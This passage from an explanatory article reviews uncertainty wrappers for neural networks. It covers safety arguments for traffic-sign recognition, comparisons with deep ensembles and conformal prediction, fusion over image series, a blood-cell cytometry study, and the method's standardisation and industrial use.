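| Also the GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

In the basic case, one wrong label in a thousand cuts the number of signs the network may miss by more than half, from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. A common alternative is to clean the labels as far as is reasonably practicable and ignore the remaining faults. Kläs and colleagues reject this because, in their experience, making those faults negligible would usually take far more than a reasonable effort.

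The example also shows how large the statistical margin is. A network with 200 misses in 100,000 images has an observed failure rate of 0.002, but its upper bound is about 0.0026. The network would narrowly fail even the most relaxed requirement of 0.0025, which allows about 192 misses once the margin is included.

The inputs to the argument do not all have the same standing:

| Input | Value | Basis |
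|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the test | as required above | Statistics: misses among 100,000 images |
| Runtime detection of misses | 0.30 | Statistics: 85 of about 200 misses caught |
| Labelling faults | 0.001 | Statistics, such as how often annotators agree |
| Use outside the scope | 0.0005 | Fleet data and expert judgement |
| Effect of the GPS check | 0.495 | Available data and expert judgement |

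The confidence level of 0.9999 applies to the first two rows. Each of these bounds can fail with a probability of up to 0.01%, so the chance that both hold is at least 99.98%. For use outside the scope, Kläs and colleagues say that a purely statistical estimate is usually impossible and ask for expert estimates pessimistic enough to match the confidence level. There is no test of whether the experts' estimates are pessimistic enough.

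An error in the expert estimate can matter as much as an error in the test. If the true probability of use outside the scope were 0.001 instead of 0.0005, the failure rate in testing would have to be 0.0010 instead of 0.0015 before any runtime checks, and more test images would not reveal the mistake. The probability also grows over time as signs and streets change. Once it reached 0.002, even a network that never missed a sign in testing would fail to meet the target without runtime checks.

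## How well wrappers have performed in tests

In their 2020 paper, Kläs and Jöckel tested the framework on pedestrian detection in simulated street scenes. They report that scope checks reduced variance, grouping raised resolution, calibration improved reliability, and confidence limits made overconfidence less likely, which matched the role of each part in the Brier score.

The first two effects follow largely from the definitions. Suppose a detector is wrong in 10% of 900 cases inside the scope and in 50% of 100 cases outside it. Its overall error rate is 14%, so the variance is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.12. If the scope check rejects the 100 outside cases, the variance falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The detector is no better than before, but the system relies on fewer of its outputs. A check that wrongly rejected difficult cases inside the scope would also lower the variance, so the number of rejected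 cases matters as much as the score. Similarly, if engineers split a group in two, the resolution on the same data rises if the halves have different error rates and stays the same if they don't.

Confidence limits slightly reduce the reliability gained through calibration. If a leaf has a true error rate of 5% and a bound of 7.5%, the 2.5-point margin adds 0.025², or about 0.0006, to the leaf's unreliability.

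An evaluation of this kind can show that each part of a wrapper works as intended, but not whether a wrapper performs better than other methods.

### Comparison with deep ensembles

Jöckel and Kläs made the first such comparison in 2021, against deep ensembles. An ensemble averages the scores of several networks. When the networks disagree, the average is less decisive, which signals higher uncertainty.

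The benchmark covered undesirable conditions that networks meet in practice, such as a shortage of training data. According to Gerber and colleagues, wrappers were especially beneficial in those conditions. A plausible reason is that networks trained on the same few examples can agree on the same wrong answer, which makes them look certain. A wrapper's bound comes from errors counted on separate data, so it rises if the shortage made the network worse.

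Ensembles also make the answers more accurate, an advantage that this comparison of uncertainty estimates leaves out. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) reports sizable gains in accuracy over single networks. However, an ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one. To reduce this, the paper proposes spreading the ensemble over time, so that successive images of the same object go to different members. Engineers can also combine the two methods by putting a wrapper around an ensemble.

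### Comparison with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a closer rival, because it also works with any model and also comes with a statistical guarantee. Instead of one answer and a probability of error, it produces a set of possible answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the usual aim as marginal coverage: the set C(X) for an input X should contain the true answer Y with a chosen probability,

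P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, the set has to contain the right answer 95% of the time.

In one common way to build the sets for traffic signs, engineers apply the network to labelled calibration images and record the score it gives the correct class each time. If this score is at least 0.04 in 95% of the images, the set for a new image contains every class that scores 0.04 or more (the exact threshold includes a small correction for the sample size). On a clear day, "speed limit 50" might score 0.97 and no other class more than 0.02, so the set has one member. In fog, the scores might be 0.60 for 50, 0.30 for 80 and 0.07 for 30, so the set contains all three limits, and its larger size indicates higher uncertainty.

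For the foggy image, a wrapper would report "speed limit 50" with an upper bound of perhaps 45% on the probability that this is wrong. This is more useful than a set of possible signs if the system has to accept or reject a single answer, but the set is more useful if the car can act on the alternatives, for example by driving at 30 until it has a better view. With only two classes, such as "stop sign" and "no stop sign", a set containing both doesn't show which is more likely. Jöckel and colleagues chose a wrapper for their study of blood cells partly because each network there made a yes-or-no decision.

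The guarantees also differ. The 95% is an average over all inputs, so coverage can be much lower in some conditions. For example, if 80% of images were taken in dry weather and 20% in rain, coverage of 98% and 83% respectively would average 95%.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration datasets, so a team that calibrates once on a small dataset can end up with coverage below the target. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 95%, about one predictor in twenty will cover less than 91% of new cases, by the standard formula for this procedure. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a guarantee about the coverage of a single predictor instead. A wrapper's confidence level is already this kind of guarantee, since it limits the chance that a single calibration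 produces a bound that is too low.

In 2023, Jöckel and colleagues compared a wrapper, conformal prediction and an uncertainty method built into the model on two tasks. The wrapper was the most reliable at one of them, estimating the probability that a single answer is wrong. They acknowledge that conformal prediction was not designed for this task, so the result is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

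The second task was to produce sets, which is the purpose of conformal prediction. Combining the two methods gave the best adaptivity and conditional coverage. Adaptivity means that sets grow for hard inputs and shrink for easy ones. Conditional coverage means that the promised percentage also holds within particular groups of inputs, such as the rainy images above. A wrapper can plausibly help with both because its tree already separates situations by how often the model fails in them. For an engineer, this is the more useful of the two results because it suggests that the wrapper's information about rain or darkness can help even when the task calls for a different form of output.

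### Several images of the same sign

In their 2023 study, Groß and colleagues used the fact that a car's camera photographs a traffic sign many times as the car approaches. A buffer stores the network's outputs for one sign, and the system empties it when the tracking component detects a new sign. After each image, the fused answer is the network's most frequent answer so far, or the most recent one if there is a tie.

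The network misread 7.89% of single images. Voting reduced this to 5.57%, averaged over series of ten images. Voting doesn't help on the first two images, because the first has only one vote and two conflicting votes tie. By the tenth image, the error rate was 3.69%. Part of that later improvement occurs because the sign fills more pixels as the car approaches, which makes single images easier to read too. The error rate was still falling at the tenth image, so longer series might reduce it further.

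Voting makes the answer more accurate but complicates the uncertainty estimate. Suppose the network reads 50, 80, 50 and 50, and an ordinary wrapper gives these outputs uncertainties of 0.05, 0.30, 0.04 and 0.02. The fused answer is 50. Existing proposals combine the four estimates by a fixed rule:

- The naive rule multiplies them, which gives 0.000012. This would be right only if the errors within a series were independent, which they are not.
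- The opportune rule takes the lowest, 0.02. It tends to pick out whichever estimate happens to be too low.
- The worst-case rule takes the highest, 0.30, even though three of the four readings agree.

Groß and colleagues instead gave the decision tree four more quality factors and calibrated it on fused answers. The factors are the share of outputs that match the fused answer (3/4 in the example), the number of images so far (4), the number of different answers (2), and the total certainty of the matching outputs (0.95 + 0.96 + 0.98 = 2.89). The tree learns from data how agreement between outputs relates to the chance of error, without assuming that the errors are independent.

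The results were as follows, with the resolution calculated from the unspecificity that Groß and colleagues report.

| Answers and estimates | Brier score | Variance | Resolution | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images, basic wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.0726 | 0.0075 | 0.000007 |
| Fused, basic wrapper | 0.0498 | 0.0526 | 0.0039 | 0.000039 |
| Fused, naive rule | 0.0490 | 0.0526 | 0.0092 | 0.0056 |
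| Fused, worst-case rule | 0.0588 | 0.0526 | 0.0038 | 0.0000005 |
| Fused, opportune rule | 0.0481 | 0.0526 | 0.0060 | 0.00018 |
| Fused, series-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0526 | 0.0180 | 0 |

The Brier score fell from 0.0661 to 0.0356. Voting alone lowered it to 0.0498, slightly more than half of the improvement, and the series-aware wrapper accounted for the rest.

The Brier score's components show why the second step was necessary. Voting lowered the variance by removing errors, but the basic wrapper's resolution fell by almost half because its estimate depended only on the latest image, which is a poor guide to whether a vote over several images is right. A constant uncertainty estimate of 5.57% for every fused answer would have a Brier score equal to the variance, 0.0526. The basic wrapper scored only about 5% better than that, and the worst-case rule scored worse. With the new factors,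 resolution rose to 0.0180, about a third of the variance.

The Brier score alone can be misleading. The naive rule had a slightly better Brier score than the basic wrapper on fused answers, but its overconfidence was more than a hundred times higher. Groß and colleagues found the rule overconfident at almost every level of estimated uncertainty.

Most of the wrapper's gain came from one simple factor, the share of matching outputs. Adding only this to the original factors gave a Brier score of 0.0370. Adding the total certainty as well lowered the score to 0.0356, and the other two factors made no further difference. Engineers who want a smaller tree to check could probably leave those two out, although Groß and colleagues want experiments on other datasets before settling on a best set of factors.

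For a vehicle, the distribution of the bounds matters more than the average score. The series-aware wrapper gave its lowest bound, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, in 65.9% of cases. The basic wrapper's lowest bound on single images was more than twice as high and applied to just over half as many cases. The remaining 34.1% of the series-aware wrapper's cases contain nearly all the errors. The overall error rate was 5.57%, so if the 0.72% bound holds, at least 15% of the fused answers in those cases were wrong. A system that required an error probability below 1% would therefore have to use another source of information or slow the vehicle about a third of the time.

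The zero in the overconfidence column is encouraging. Images from one series are far from independent, but in this test the dependence did not push any group's bound below its observed error rate. However, the test series came from the same collection as the calibration series, and the researchers added weather and dirt to both in the same way, so a mismatch between these artificial defects and real ones would not show up in the results.

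Groß and colleagues expect the results to carry over to natural images. They cite the realism of the added defects and improvements of similar size in other work on combining outputs. That other work supports the gain from voting more than the gain from the new wrapper.

### Blood cells

The 2023 blood-cell study tested wrappers outside the automotive domain, using measured data without added defects. In flow cytometry, a blood sample flows through a narrow chamber so that lasers illuminate one cell at a time. Fluorescent antibodies attached to the cells emit light that differs between cell types. Experts normally plot these signals in pairs and draw boundaries around each population, a procedure called manual gating. The share of each cell type helps them diagnose immune system disorders.

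Jöckel and colleagues had one sample from each of 100 healthy donors, with roughly 65,000 measured cells per sample. They used 33 samples for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing. Four small neural networks each recognised one cell type. One recognised lymphocytes, a group of white blood cells, and the other three recognised the lymphocyte subtypes B cells, T cells and natural killer cells. Each network had its own wrapper, at a confidence level of 0.99.

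The researchers designed new quality factors because cell data have no direct equivalent of rain or darkness. The simplest were the signal intensities. Another was how densely other cells from the same sample surround a cell in the plots. For a third, the researchers grouped cells into clusters and measured what share of a cell's cluster received the same prediction as that cell. The last two factors adjust to each new sample and are based on the idea that a cell is harder to judge in a sparse region or a mixed cluster. The researchers also tried two separate trees, one for cells that the network assigned to the target type and one for the rest.

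Natural killer cells were the hardest subtype and benefited clearly:

| Wrapper for natural killer cells | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, intensities only | .00511 | .00088 | .00014 |
| Density and cluster factors, one tree | .00438 | .00036 | .00010 |
| Density and cluster factors, two trees | .00429 | .00055 | .00024 |

The best Brier score is 16% below the baseline. The baseline is a simple wrapper, so this difference shows the benefit of better quality factors, not an advantage over another method. The two-tree version also had more overconfidence than the baseline. For a safety-related use, the single tree looks like the better choice because its Brier score is only 2% worse than the best and its overconfidence is less than half as high. For B and T cells, where the networks made very few errors, the extra factors did not improve on the intensities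 and the predicted type.

Doctors need the share of each cell type in a sample, so Jöckel and colleagues also turned the estimates for single cells into a range for each share. The lower limit for the number of lymphocytes is the sum of the certainties of all cells predicted to be lymphocytes. The upper limit is the number of predicted lymphocytes plus the sum of the uncertainties of all other cells. Suppose a network labels 300 of 1,000 cells as lymphocytes, with an uncertainty of 2% each, and the other 700 have an uncertainty of 1% each. The range is then 294 to 307 cells, or 29.4% to 30.7%.

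In most test samples, the range contained the true share, and it tended to be wider where the network's prediction was visibly off. Three samples show what a user could learn from a wide range of natural killer cells:

- In sample 26, the network was right and the experts' boundary was less accurate. The wrapper had learned from such boundaries, so it gave high uncertainties to cells that manual gating would usually have labelled differently. A user who checked the plot would accept the network's answer.
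- In sample 28, two populations overlapped. Another look by an expert would not have helped much. The laboratory needed a new blood sample or different markers.
- In sample 18, the network was wrong, and the range was too narrow to contain the true share. The wrapper did highlight the cluster where the errors were, so manual gating could have corrected the result.

Jöckel and colleagues suggest that the chosen confidence level and dependence in the calibration data both contributed to the failure in sample 18. The 2.3 million cells in the calibration set come from only 33 donors. The researchers consider it nearly impossible in practice to collect independent cells, because this would take an unrealistic number of blood samples.

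The range can also be wrong even if every bound for single cells is correct, because the bounds describe average error rates over many donors. Adding them up limits the number of errors to expect on average, but one person's sample can contain many more. The confidence level of 0.99 therefore does not mean that the range is right for 99% of donors. Estimating how often it fails would require counting donors instead of cells. Even if sample 18 were the only failure among the 34 test samples, the upper bound on the failure rate at 99% confidence would be about 18%.

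All the donors were healthy, which also matters for the scope because a laboratory would use the method to find disorders, and patients with a disorder may have unusual cells. Jöckel and colleagues propose the usual range of signal intensities, or the patient's age and gender, as possible scope factors.

### The breadth of the evidence

The image-series study also left out the scope model, since all its images came from within the scope. Its results therefore describe only the part of the bound that comes from the tree. The experiments in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* tested scope checks separately, using the same collection of German traffic signs. A joint test on that collection could show how the combined bound behaves when a car leaves the scope, which is when the driver would depend on it most.

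The driving tests are also limited because the researchers created the bad conditions, in both the simulated scenes and the altered photographs, and so could know exactly how much rain or dirt there was. A car's sensors make mistakes, which would probably lower the resolution even where calibration keeps the bounds valid. The blood-cell study is more realistic in this respect because the wrapper computed every factor from the measurements.

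Kläs and Jöckel co-wrote every wrapper study described here. In the blood-cell study, their partners came from another Fraunhofer institute, and a university hospital supplied the data. No group without ties to the developers appears to have published a test. The researchers report results that count against their method, such as sample 18, but they also chose the tasks, the quality factors and the rival methods. An outside team might find useful factors harder to identify.

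More recent developments concern adoption more than performance. DIN, the German standards organisation, published a specification on uncertainty in machine learning in January 2024. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, the specification compiles requirements for estimating uncertainty and uses wrappers as an example of how to meet them. Kläs was deputy chairman of the group behind the specification and calls himself "certainly somewhat biased" in recommending it.

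At least one industrial project has also used a wrapper. Fraunhofer IESE's undated *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project with IAV GmbH, an automotive engineering company. The partners applied a wrapper to one of IAV's existing AI components, and the institute trained IAV's staff in workshops. According to the institute, developers can find types of situations with high uncertainty early enough to change the design, and a vehicle can keep a function running in easy conditions instead of always assuming the worst case. The institute gives no error rates or bounds for the component, so the project shows that a company could build a wrapper with the institute's help, but not how well the wrapper worked.
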